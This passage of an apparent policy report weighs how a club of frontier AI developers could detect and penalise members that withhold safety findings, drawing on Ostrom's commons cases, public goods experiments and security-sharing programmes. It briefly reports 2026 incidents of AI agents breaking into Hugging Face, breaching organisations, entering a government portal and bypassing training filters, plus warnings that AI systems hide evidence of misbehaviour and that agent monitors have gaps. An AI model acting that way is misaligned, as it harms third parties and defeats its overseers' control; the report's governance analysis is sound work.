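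One evaluator working at several companies could make better comparisons. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so an outside body has already seen confidential material from most of the Forum's members. If only some members admitted evaluators, the club would be more likely to catch them holding back than to catch the others, which would discourage openness.

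Evaluators that hold several developers' secrets are attractive targets for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in the first and probed its infrastructure in the second, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators may also have reasons to be lenient with a company. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

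Even an independent evaluator with full access can miss an event that the company's own systems failed to record. In a three-week exercise, one employee each from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### Staff who speak up

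Employees may know what their company found and whether it chose to keep quiet, so a single tip can reveal what months of counting reports would not. They also have a lot to lose by speaking up. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. He argues that even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage others from talking to outsiders. All three researchers have said that the new evaluator agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

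Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A club could go further and have its members promise not to punish anyone who tells the secretariat about an unreported finding. It would still have to check each tip, because an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge.

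### Who revealed the agent incidents of 2026?

The remaining method is to wait for an incident to become public and compare it with what the member told the club. This takes little effort, and the agent incidents of 2026 give some idea of how well it might work.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report covers the Hugging Face attack. Two news agencies reported two other cases: Anadolu in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, and the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Fladgate describes the Australian case.

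| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 days after it ended |
| Claude models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 months or more for the earliest |
| An OpenAI agent gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | About 3 months |
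| An OpenAI agent got past internet filters during training | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | 5 days at most |

A victim revealed one of these incidents, a head of government revealed another, and the developers revealed the other two. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also lists independent researchers and government evaluators among those who revealed recent incidents.

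The table leaves out incidents that stayed secret, so it cannot show how often incidents come out. It probably also makes detection look easier than it would be for most of the information a club wants. A company whose systems have been breached may notice and complain, but outsiders have nothing to notice when a developer finds a jailbreak and quietly fixes its own model.

A club could not rely on mandatory reporting to reveal what a member withholds. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

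A club would also need to know when a developer learned of an incident. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a club could not fairly blame it for failing to report the attack before then. But Fortune reported that OpenAI had also suffered an internal breach, which it connected to the attack only after Hugging Face's disclosure. If OpenAI already knew of that breach, the club could ask why it had not reported it.

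The 2026 incidents seem to fall within the scope of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which covers offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. It is not public whether anyone told the Forum about any of them before the news broke. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. This suggests that some people in the industry had not received those details privately. It is weak evidence about the Forum, though, because the executives may have worked for companies outside it or wanted OpenAI to inform the public too.

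## Why begin with small penalties?

With detection this imperfect, a club will sometimes accuse a member that has withheld nothing. If the club expels members the first time it judges them guilty, it loses a good contributor with each such mistake. Smaller penalties make these mistakes less harmful, but they also deter free-riders less.

### The cost of accusing an honest member

The false accusation rate, e, is the chance that the club judges a member to have held back when that member contributed in full. Suppose that in the five-member example e is 5% in each period, δ is 0.9, and the other four members stay and contribute whatever happens to the fifth.

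If the first guilty verdict brings permanent expulsion, the value V of honest membership is given by

V = 5 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V.

V is then about 34.5, compared with 50 in a club that makes no mistakes. A member that withholds for one period saves 3 but raises its chance of a guilty verdict from 5% to q. It does better to contribute when

0.9 × (q − 0.05) × 34.5 ≥ 3,

which means a q of at least about 15%. Without false accusations, about 7% was enough. Mistakes weaken the threat because an honest member has less to lose and may lose it anyway.

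Now suppose each guilty verdict brings only a one-period suspension. Honest membership is worth about 47.8, because a mistake harms the member little. But a verdict harms a free-rider equally little, so the club needs a q of about 75% to deter withholding. A club that relies on tips and gaps in the record is unlikely to catch three out of four free-riders in the period when they withhold.

Graduated sanctions fall between the two. In the simplest version, the club warns a member after the first guilty verdict and expels it after the second.

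| What a guilty verdict brings | Value of honest membership | q needed to deter a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion at once | 34.5 | 15% |
| A permanent warning, then expulsion | 45.2 | 36% |
| A warning that lapses after four clean periods, then expulsion if there is another verdict before it lapses | 47.3 | 61% |
| A one-period suspension every time | 47.8 | 75% |

A permanent warning takes nothing from the member at first. It deters because the next verdict would mean expulsion, which immediately lowers the value of membership from 45.2 to 34.5. A warning that lapsed after one clean period would lower that value by only about 2, too little to deter a first offence even if detection were certain.

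A ladder does let members offend once with only a light penalty. If q were 25%, a member facing a permanent warning would withhold information until the club warned it, which would take four periods on average, and only then start contributing.

The club also learns more by waiting for a second verdict. Suppose that q is 50% and that the others initially see a 10% chance that a member is withholding everything. They should raise that estimate to 53% after one guilty verdict and to 92% after two in a row. This assumes that the club's mistakes are independent. A developer with unusually good safeguards might look suspicious every quarter for the same innocent reason, and repeating the test would not clear it.

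The table makes immediate expulsion look better than it is because it assumes the other members stay. In a club of five honest members, the chance of at least one wrongful verdict in a period is about 23%. With immediate expulsion, the club would lose its first innocent member after four or five periods on average, and the remaining four would then net 3 a period instead of 5.

### Low fines and close watching

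Farmers and villagers had been using graduated sanctions for centuries before economists analysed them. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, studied common-pool resources such as pastures, forests and irrigation water, which many people use and which overuse can deplete. From arrangements that had lasted for generations, she drew eight design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
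2. The rules on use and upkeep suit local conditions.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties for breaking the rules depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, several layers of organisation share the work.

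Ostrom's case for small penalties assumes that most people will keep a rule if they believe others are keeping it. When a guard catches someone, that person learns that the guards would probably catch the neighbours too, and so has less reason to feel foolish for complying. The offender also loses some reputation, which may be punishment enough. A heavy fine on someone who normally complies but broke a rule in an emergency could cause resentment and make further breaches more likely. Ostrom expects penalties to rise with repeated offences, because these threaten everyone else's willingness to comply.

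A court for the irrigation canals of Valencia, Spain, meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. Farmers on each of seven canals elect a chief officer, who must farm land on that canal, and these officers serve as judges. They hear cases in public without lawyers and decide immediately. The officer of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

Records of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which ran a similar system. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. The rules allowed high fines, but offenders usually paid a few pennies at most, depending on the seriousness of the offence, economic conditions and probably what they could afford. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 such thefts a year, or 0.8% of those chances. Guards must have missed some, but even if the true number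 were four times as high, the rate would be only about 3%.

Castellón combined those low fines with intense monitoring. Guards imposed more than one fine a day, farmers waiting for water watched the people ahead of them, and about a third of irrigators had a run-in with a guard each year. In terms of the five-member example, q was high, which small penalties need in order to work. An AI club with weaker monitoring would need its penalties to rise faster.

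Ostrom's Japanese cases, which she takes from research by Margaret McKean, have more levels of penalty. The villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka held mountain land in common and opened it for harvesting only on set dates. In most villages, hired "detectives" patrolled on horseback. They dealt with an occasional offender quietly, by demanding cash or sake, which they kept. The offender also lost the illegal harvest and had to pay the village a fine to recover any confiscated tools and horses. These fines ranged from very low to extremely high. For the worst offences, the villagers could ostracise and ultimately banish the offender.

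McKean gives no infraction rate for these villages, though she describes compliance as very high. Her examples show how much the penalty depended on the reason for the offence. A detective in Hirano found about thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They believed the headman had set the opening date too late to save their vegetable crops. Their fine was a donation to the village school. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one village broke the rules, and witnesses kept quiet because they thought the hardship was temporary. In another village, Shiwa, a drought made stealing water both tempting and very harmful, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night.

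### How well does the sanctions principle hold up?

Ostrom drew her principles from arrangements that had survived, so those cases alone cannot show that graduated sanctions helped them survive. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) also covers failures. Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and coded 77 cases, recording where possible whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully.

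Of the 77 cases, 36 gave enough information to judge graduated sanctions. Thirteen of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions succeeded, as did 4 of the 16 without them. Cox and colleagues call this moderate support. The evidence was much stronger for monitors who answer to the users. Of the 28 communities with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without them.

These comparisons cannot establish cause. Communities that cooperate well for other reasons may also find it easier to agree on penalties. Worsening conditions can also lead to more enforcement. Cox and colleagues describe a statistical study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards and imposed more fines when their forests were already deteriorating.

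The review also contains a warning against relying on written rules. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest successfully. Some critics argue that communities with strong social ties don't need sanctions. In one district of Zimbabwe, for instance, people preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus about water rather than impose penalties. That approach depended on family ties, shared labour and church groups, and competing companies have no obvious equivalent.

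### Why a club of developers is different

Common-pool resources run out. Ostrom, in *Reformulating the Commons*, warns that users are likely to overuse an unregulated one and may destroy it. A jailbreak report, by contrast, is as useful to the fifth developer that reads it as to the first. A club therefore doesn't need to ration reading, but it has difficulty getting members to write reports.

The closest parallel in Ostrom's cases is shared maintenance work. In the Japanese villages, each household had to help with tasks such as the annual burning of the common land, and the village kept accounts of who had contributed. It excused a household only for illness, family tragedy or a lack of able-bodied adults. Ostrom points out that a household could evade even a simple duty to send one person for a day's work by sending a child. A developer that reports only trivial jailbreaks evades its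 duty in much the same way.

Rivalry is a more serious difference. In Castellón, whoever brought a successful accusation received a third of the fine. Competing developers may accuse one another without such a reward, so a club should keep early penalties private and not let any member impose them alone. A loss of reputation may also matter less to a company than to a farmer who will live beside the same neighbours for life.

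A single breach can also do much more harm. A farmer who steals one turn of water hurts a few people downstream, while a developer that conceals a way to make any model help with a biological weapon could endanger a great many. Starting with a query makes sense when a report about a minor weakness is late, but a club would need to skip the lower steps if a member concealed something that dangerous.

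### Penalties in the laboratory and in a sugar cartel

In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2023) had participants share a common-pool resource in a laboratory game. Some groups used strict sanctions, while others used graduated ones that depended on a person's history of breaking the rules. Graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term. The results only partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when groups choose them than when someone imposes them. Because experiments can hold other conditions constant, this is more direct evidence than the field cases offer, but the participants were deciding how much to take from a shared resource, while companies in a club decide what to disclose.

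Heavy early penalties may be counterproductive because they reduce what the offender can contribute later. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) make this argument with the example of hunters who punish an idle companion. The punishment leaves both him and his punishers weaker for the next day's hunt, so everyone eats less. But cooperation may also break down if the hunters never punish anyone. Similarly, a developer that loses access to a club's findings could end up with less secure models and fewer insights to share, though the hunting example does not measure this effect.

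The Sugar Institute, a trade association of competing American sugar refiners, enforced a code of ethics whose rules made price cuts easier to detect. It never fixed prices or set production quotas, according to Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*. A trade association has less power to audit its members than a head office has to audit its divisions, and an AI club would face the same limit.

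In a 2001 article on the same refiners, Genesove and Mullin found that the refiners discussed suspected cheating before retaliating, and that the retaliation was mild. This suggests that rivals can respond to suspected cheating without immediately ending their cooperation. Talking first also lets a suspected firm explain itself, which is valuable when the evidence is ambiguous. The precedent is awkward, however, because detecting price cuts helped the refiners at their customers' expense, and the government's case against them reached the Supreme Court in 1936.

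### A ladder for an AI club

A club could turn these lessons into seven steps. The time limits and voting thresholds below are examples for a club with five members and an independent secretariat.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Query | An anomaly, such as a long silence or a model that already resisted a supposedly new jailbreak | Any member of the secretariat's staff |
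| Private notice | No adequate reply within 14 days, or evidence that the member probably withheld a finding | Head of the secretariat |
| Letter to the member's board | A second probable omission within two years, or a false statement to the club | Head of the secretariat, with an outside reviewer's agreement |
| Delayed access to findings | Clear evidence of a serious omission, after the member has had a chance to reply | Panel of three outside experts |
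| Loss of vote | A further omission, or refusal to cooperate with the panel | The same panel |
| Suspension | Clear evidence of repeated or grave withholding, from at least two independent sources | Panel establishes the facts; three of the other four members approve |
| Expulsion | Continued withholding after suspension, or deliberate concealment of a critical finding | Panel establishes the facts, with a right of appeal; three of the other four members approve |

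Weak evidence is enough for the early steps because answering a mistaken query takes a member perhaps an afternoon. The query also serves the purpose of the refiners' discussions, and the secretariat should record the answer whether or not it finds fault. A letter to the board brings the matter to people who can overrule the managers responsible. The nuclear industry has used this form of pressure before.

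How often a penalty follows depends partly on who decides. In an experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues, participants contributed most to a common project when individuals could impose punishments or rewards. They contributed less when a majority had to agree and least when the decision had to be unanimous, and groups often failed to reach agreement. But individuals with that power can also punish people who contribute a lot, which is a particular danger among competitors. In the table, the secretariat therefore imposes the light penalties, and only suspension and expulsion require a vote. The vote never has to be unanimous, and the accused member can't take part in it, as in Valencia's water court.

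Delayed access would often be a better penalty than suspension. Suppose that in the five-member example a delay halves the value of what the offender receives, from 8 to 4. If the offender still contributes, it nets 1 a period instead of 5, while suspension would leave it with 0. The two penalties are almost equally severe for the offender, but under suspension each other member also loses the 2 it would have received from the offender's contribution. Delay works only while the offender keeps contributing, so the club has to be ready to move to the next step if the contributions stop.

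Neither penalty should apply to urgent warnings. If the club knew of an imminent attack on a suspended member's model, keeping quiet would endanger the public as well as the member. The club could still withhold research, test data and advice on improving safeguards, which are valuable to a developer but less urgent.

A member that loses its right to vote for withholding information still receives the club's safety information, but it can no longer help decide other members' cases or weaken the rules. This penalty alone would probably deter little unless the club's decisions affected something members cared about, such as shared standards for grading jailbreaks.

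A club that uses a ladder of penalties must also keep warnings on file long enough to deter offences. If each period in the example is a quarter, keeping a warning for two years of good conduct instead of one lowers the q needed to deter a first offence from 61% to about 45%. A club with weak monitoring should therefore keep warnings for longer, although this also exposes honest members to a second mistaken verdict for longer.

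Raising penalties one step at a time could be too slow to deter a developer that expects to win the race. If each step took three months, the developer would face expulsion 18 months after the first query. Even if the club noticed the withholding at once, that would be barely soon enough to deter a developer that sees a 5% chance each month of no longer needing the club, and far too late for one that sees a 10% chance. Delayed access would start to hurt the developer after nine months, but by then it might have little use for the others' findings. For serious omissions, the club would have to begin with delayed access or suspension, so it would need to gather strong evidence quickly.

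## Does the threat of exclusion raise contributions in experiments?

Escalating penalties depend on members fearing the most severe one, expulsion. Economists have tested whether people contribute more when others can exclude them, mostly with the public goods game. In this game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally among the members, whatever each put in. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member does best by keeping their own money.

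### Expulsion for the rest of the game

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman had groups of 16 students play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each student received 10 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar put into the fund paid each member 0.20. In the version with expulsion, students saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the members voted to expel someone, that person spent the remaining rounds in a second group, whose members received only 5 dollars a round. Each student who voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, or about one real cent.

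Without expulsion, contributions started at 67% of what the students had received and fell to 8% by the last round. When the same students played with expulsion, contributions started at 83% and reached almost 98% by round 12. Other groups played with expulsion twice, and in their second game everyone still in the main group contributed everything in rounds 10 to 13.

The groups needed few expulsions to achieve this. Those that had first played without the threat expelled 4.5 of their 16 members on average. Those that faced it from the start expelled an average of 2.25 in their first game and 1.25 in their second. They expelled only the lowest contributor at the time or the two lowest together. Students who received some votes, but too few to be expelled, usually responded by giving more. Average earnings were higher in every game with expulsion than in any game without it, even counting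 the people expelled.

A student who cared only about money would never have voted to expel anyone, because the group lost whatever the expelled person would have contributed, on top of the fee. Expelled students had been contributing about 6 experimental dollars a round on average, which earned each of the others 1.20. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that some people dislike free-riding enough to pay to punish it, which makes the threat credible. But 1.20 experimental dollars was worth only about four US cents, and a developer that voted to expel a rival could lose far more.

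In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) used groups of six, so that losing a member mattered more. Their 96 students in Bonn played ten rounds with exclusion and ten without, and half of them played the exclusion rounds first. Every token in the fund paid 0.6 to each member. After each round, members could each vote for free to exclude one other person, and three votes were enough to exclude someone from a group of five or six. An excluded student took no further part but received 10 tokens a round until the end.

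Contributions fell sharply in the rounds without exclusion. With exclusion, the remaining members contributed more than 80% of their tokens after the first few rounds. The figure was still about 70% when excluded members were counted as contributing nothing. Average earnings rose too, although the evidence for this was weaker when Maier-Rigaud and colleagues compared whole groups over all ten rounds. The 16 groups excluded 33 of the 96 students, or about two per group. Sixteen of those exclusions came in the first two rounds and eight in the last two, when contributions were falling again.

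### Fines, warnings and the choice to have exclusion

Fines can raise contributions as much as the threat of exclusion does. In experiments such as those of Fehr and Gächter (2000), members can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues report that such fines bring contributions close to the maximum, but that groups do not earn significantly more after paying for them. Exclusion can be cheaper if the threat alone keeps most members contributing.

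Levy's *Two strikes and you are out!* (2019) tested whether groups should have to warn members before excluding them. Students in Sydney played in groups of six for ten rounds at a time, and each token in the fund paid 0.4 to every member. They gave one another disapproval points, and a student who received more than half the possible total in a round had to leave the group. Under a two-strike rule, the student got only a strike the first time this happened and had to leave the second time.

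Under the two-strike rule, students contributed 6.25 of their 10 tokens on average before a strike and 7.33 after it. Both rules raised contributions compared with no exclusion, but immediate exclusion raised them more, because under the two-strike rule nobody was at risk of exclusion until their first strike. Groups averaged 4.60 members under the two-strike rule and 5.08 under immediate exclusion, and Levy found no significant difference in how often the two kinds of group excluded people. The experiment had only 17 groups.

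Giving a warning before expulsion weakened the deterrent, as in the earlier calculation. But Levy's students saw exactly what each person contributed, so the experiment could not show how much warnings limit the harm from mistaken accusations.

Groups often adopt exclusion when they can. Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019) let groups in a public goods game vote on whether to allow it. According to Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez (2021), in *Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups*, a substantial and growing share of the groups voted for exclusion, and contributions rose by about 80%.

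### Temporary exclusion and return

Because a suspended member comes back, its conduct after returning matters as much as the deterrent. Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, had 208 people in Lyon play 20 rounds in groups of four, withdrawing from a shared fund rather than contributing to one. The fund started each round with 20 units per active member, and each active member could withdraw up to 20. Every unit left in the fund paid 0.4 units to each active member. Two votes were enough to exclude someone, and voting was free. An excluded person received 10 units a round.

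| Length of exclusion | Share of the fund that members left in place | New exclusions per group per round |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 15% | – |
| One round | 49% | 0.88 |
| Three rounds | 75% | 0.33 |
| One to three rounds, chosen by vote | 64% | 0.43 |

Longer exclusion was a stronger deterrent, and groups used it less often. Baier and colleagues cite a similar finding by Neuhofer and Kittel (2015) that contributions were higher when exclusion was permanent than when it lasted one round. But average earnings in Lyon, including those of excluded members, were no higher than in groups without exclusion. The reported earnings imply that more than a fifth of members were excluded at any given time.

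When the rules fixed the length of exclusion, people who returned withdrew 5 or 6 units less than before, relative to members who had stayed in. They withdrew less after three rounds out than after one. When the group voted on the length, people who had been out for two or three rounds withdrew about 3 units more on their return than those who had been out for one. Groups gave longer exclusions to persistent offenders, which may explain part of the difference.

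Many people also came back wanting revenge. Solda and Villeval counted how many voted, in the round of their return, to exclude everyone else in the group:

- 43% after one round out, when the rules allowed nothing else
- 27% after three rounds out, when the rules allowed nothing else
- 8% after one round out, when the group could have chosen three
- 46% after three rounds out, when the group could have chosen one.

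People apparently reacted to the intention behind the penalty as well as its length, so a club could reduce resentment by imposing a short suspension when its rules allow a longer one. For serious offences, fixing the length in the rules may work better than letting rivals vote for the maximum.

The rest of the group may also be slow to forgive. In Baier and colleagues' experiment, teams of four played 15 rounds in which each person divided 10 tokens between producing and stealing from the others. Two votes excluded someone for one round, and people paid a small fee for each vote they cast for a successful exclusion. The possibility of exclusion cut stealing from 5.7 tokens a round to 3.5, and people stole less after they returned. But people who had been excluded more often drew more votes for the same amount of theft. Rivals might likewise be more suspicious of a developer that shares nothing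 for a quarter if it has been suspended before.

Exclusion can work even when it costs the offender no money. Baier and colleagues report that Davis and Johnson (2015) deterred free-riding by letting groups shut people out of a chat. Companies may care less about social contact than students do, but their safety researchers could well mind losing access to a club's meetings.

### When the threat disappears

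In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, nobody could vote to expel anyone after the last round, and contributions dropped sharply in that round. The drop was much smaller in other experiments, where members could talk beforehand or where high contributors ended up in groups together. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that the threat of expulsion had kept students from learning to trust one another.

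Temporary exclusion has the same weakness. According to Baier and colleagues, Sheremeta and colleagues (2009) found that excluding people for one round raised contributions, but cooperation did not last after the option was removed. Baier and colleagues also count Lowen and Schmitt's (2013) *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* among the studies in which exclusion can help cooperation, though its title refers to limitations.

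A threat of exclusion can also hide which members would cooperate without it. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein tested this in *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group* (2014), a University of Essex discussion paper, with 150 people in Jena, Germany, who played in groups of five that changed after each game. First, three members each contributed up to 4 units to a small fund while the other two watched. Each onlooker could then vote to exclude one of the three, and a random draw decided whose vote counted. Finally, all five chose how much to put into a larger fund, up to 10 units each, and nobody could be excluded afterward. In one version the onlookers saw how much each member had given. In the other they saw only the amounts, not who gave them, so they could exclude only at random.

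When onlookers could identify contributors, someone who gave nothing had a 72% chance of being excluded, compared with 5% for someone who gave the full 4 units.

| | Contributors identified | Contributors anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution to the small fund (of 4) | 2.42 | 2.14 |
| Average contribution to the larger fund (of 10) | 2.89 | 4.34 |
| Share of the variation in later contributions that earlier ones explained | 3% | 31% |
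| Average profit | €3.35 | €4.58 |

In Hugh-Jones and Reinstein's explanation, selfish people copied generous ones to avoid exclusion, so the generous could no longer tell whom to trust and gave less when the stakes rose. When the researchers compare whole sessions, the reduction in giving to the larger fund is only marginally significant. They have stronger evidence that contributions made under threat were less informative.

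A developer close to a decisive lead would be in much the same position as the players in the final stage. If it had shared for years only because it feared expulsion, the other members could infer little from its record about what it would do once it no longer needed them. A club might learn more from what members share when sharing has no consequences for them, for instance in workshops that do not count towards their standing. It would learn still more if all contributions were anonymous, but then it could not penalise anyone for holding back.

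### Would developers behave like the students?

Losing a member would harm a small club more than it harmed most of these groups. In the table, the gain from cooperation is what each member earns in a round when everyone contributes fully, minus what they earn when nobody does, based on each experiment's payoffs. The five-member club is the example from earlier sections.

| Group | Gain with all members | Gain after excluding one | Loss |
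|---|---|---|---|
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues, 16 members | 22 | 20 | 9% |
| Maier-Rigaud and colleagues, 6 members | 26 | 20 | 23% |
| Levy, 6 members | 14 | 10 | 29% |
| The five-member club | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| Solda and Villeval, 4 members | 12 | 4 | 67% |

Exclusion raised average earnings in the first two experiments but not in Solda and Villeval's, where each exclusion cost the most. Their design also lowered the average by giving an excluded person only half of what everyone would have earned with no cooperation. Even so, the comparison suggests that a club of five or six should expect to benefit less from actual expulsions than the groups of 16 did, and would depend more on the threat working without anyone being expelled.

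The students also had much better evidence than a club would, since they saw what everyone gave and every token was worth the same. Solda and Villeval describe an experiment by Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues that is closer to a club's situation. A manager with imperfect information could replace members of a team whose success depended on its weakest contributor. The threat of replacement still increased cooperation, but only if it stayed in force throughout. This is encouraging for a club with imperfect monitoring, although the manager, unlike a small club of developers, had replacements available.

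In the public goods games, every member also received the same amount to contribute, so a group lost no more by excluding one person than another. In Baier and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, two people in each team of four could produce more than the other two. Teams excluded the more productive members about as often as the less productive ones, 25% of the time compared with 28%. Among members who stole the same amount, the more productive ones received slightly more votes for exclusion. But people kept what they produced unless someone stole it, so a team lost none of its own output by excluding a productive member.

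Reuben and Riedl (2013) found that punishment could overcome free-riding in a public goods game with unequal members, but as Baier and colleagues point out, that study did not include exclusion. None of these experiments tests whether people would expel a member on whose contributions the rest depend. A direct test would make one member's tokens worth several times as much to everyone as the others' tokens, then let the group vote on whether to expel that member for holding some back.

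The existing experiments give some reason to doubt that a group would expel such a member, because people voted mainly against the lowest contributors. Suppose one developer in the five-member club could send findings worth 6 to each of the others, while everyone else could send findings worth 2. If it withheld half, it would still be the largest contributor. An automatic rule that excludes whoever gives least, like the one Croson and colleagues (2015) tested, would not exclude it either. The students could recognise someone who was holding back because they knew everyone had started with the same amount, but a club does not know how much its strongest member has found.

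## Have real information clubs excluded members?

Companies that share security information have far more at stake than students in laboratory experiments, and a few have lost access to that information. The public record is small, with six arrangements that offer useful evidence. Only one of them has publicly expelled a named member, which had leaked information. No club is confirmed to have expelled a member for contributing too little.

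### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives approved makers of security software details of flaws in Microsoft's products before Microsoft releases its monthly fixes, so the companies can protect their customers as soon as the fixes arrive, according to SC Magazine's *Chinese firewall maker booted from Microsoft sharing program*. In return, the companies sign a non-disclosure agreement.

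In March 2012, code that showed how to attack a critical Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese-language forum, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*. SecurityWeek describes why suspicion fell on Microsoft's vulnerability-sharing programme. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised the code as his own. He had given it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to software makers. The Initiative denied leaking it. The code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, so it had probably come from Microsoft or a company in the programme.

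Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* (May 2012) that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, had broken its non-disclosure agreement with the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Microsoft, which did not need the other members' consent, removed DPTech from the programme and tightened its controls on the information it sent to the remaining members.

Expelling DPTech did the programme little harm. The warnings came from Microsoft, so the other security companies in MAPP kept receiving them. Windows users who relied on DPTech's firewalls lost some early protection, but DPTech could no longer leak warnings about new flaws.

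Microsoft faced a harder case in 2025. Hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software to compromise dozens of government agencies and corporations, according to a think-tank brief, FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Microsoft investigated whether a leak had made the attacks possible. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that in July Microsoft limited access for MAPP members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, which would include China.

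The word "severs" in the brief's title is too strong. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Microsoft said it would send them a more general written description of each flaw instead of demonstration code, at the same time as the fix. They would lose their head start, while competitors elsewhere could still have protection ready the day the fix was released. This resembles delayed access in the ladder of penalties for an AI club.

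Satter reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, that Microsoft would not discuss the state of its investigation or say which companies it had restricted. Microsoft therefore never publicly established that any of them had leaked anything. In 2012 it could identify and expel one company, but in 2025 it named no culprit and reduced access for a whole group, including any honest companies in it. Similarly, the firms in Green and Porter's model all lose profits after a low price whose cause nobody can trace.

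The 2025 restriction was also based on the law a member was subject to, regardless of what the member had done. A safety information club could face the same difficulty if one developer had to pass the others' findings to its government.

### Late notice for OpenBSD

In 2017 the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef discovered KRACK, a set of attacks on the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks. He told software makers in confidence and asked them to make nothing public until an agreed date, an arrangement known as an embargo. A mailing-list thread, *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, reproduces his account of what happened with the makers of OpenBSD, a free operating system.

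Vanhoef notified OpenBSD on 15 July and suggested a fix. Disclosure was planned for around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads the project, replied that it was discouraging for a programmer to write a fix and then hold it back for a month. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD release the fix without saying what it was for. The disclosure date later moved to October, after CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such disclosures, became involved. Vanhoef came to regret the compromise, because anyone who studied the fix might have worked out the flaw. He announced that he would notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes.

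OpenBSD probably didn't break any rule. Vanhoef had given it permission, and Fichtner (2017) pointed out in the thread that it released the fix on 30 August, the original date. OpenBSD would get less time to prepare future fixes because releasing this one quickly had put other systems at risk. The decision was also easy to make, since withholding early notice from OpenBSD took nothing away from the other recipients.

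OpenBSD had released a fix early once before. It patched Stack Clash, a group of memory flaws, on 18 May 2017, although the embargo ran until 30 May and Red Hat, a large Linux company, later had it extended to 19 June. *Embargoes handling*, a page on isopenbsdsecu.re, a website critical of OpenBSD, gives these dates but adds that the security firm Qualys had notified OpenBSD separately and on unknown terms, so it is unclear whether OpenBSD broke an agreement in that case either.

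### Two clubs with a duty to contribute

The private mailing list linux-distros gives organisations that package and distribute the Linux operating system advance notice of security flaws. Its rules include a requirement to contribute, which the Frontier Model Forum's published documents lack. According to Openwall (2017), the project that hosts the list, a member had to be able and willing to contribute, preferably in ways it announced in advance, and had to show actual contributions after a while as a member.

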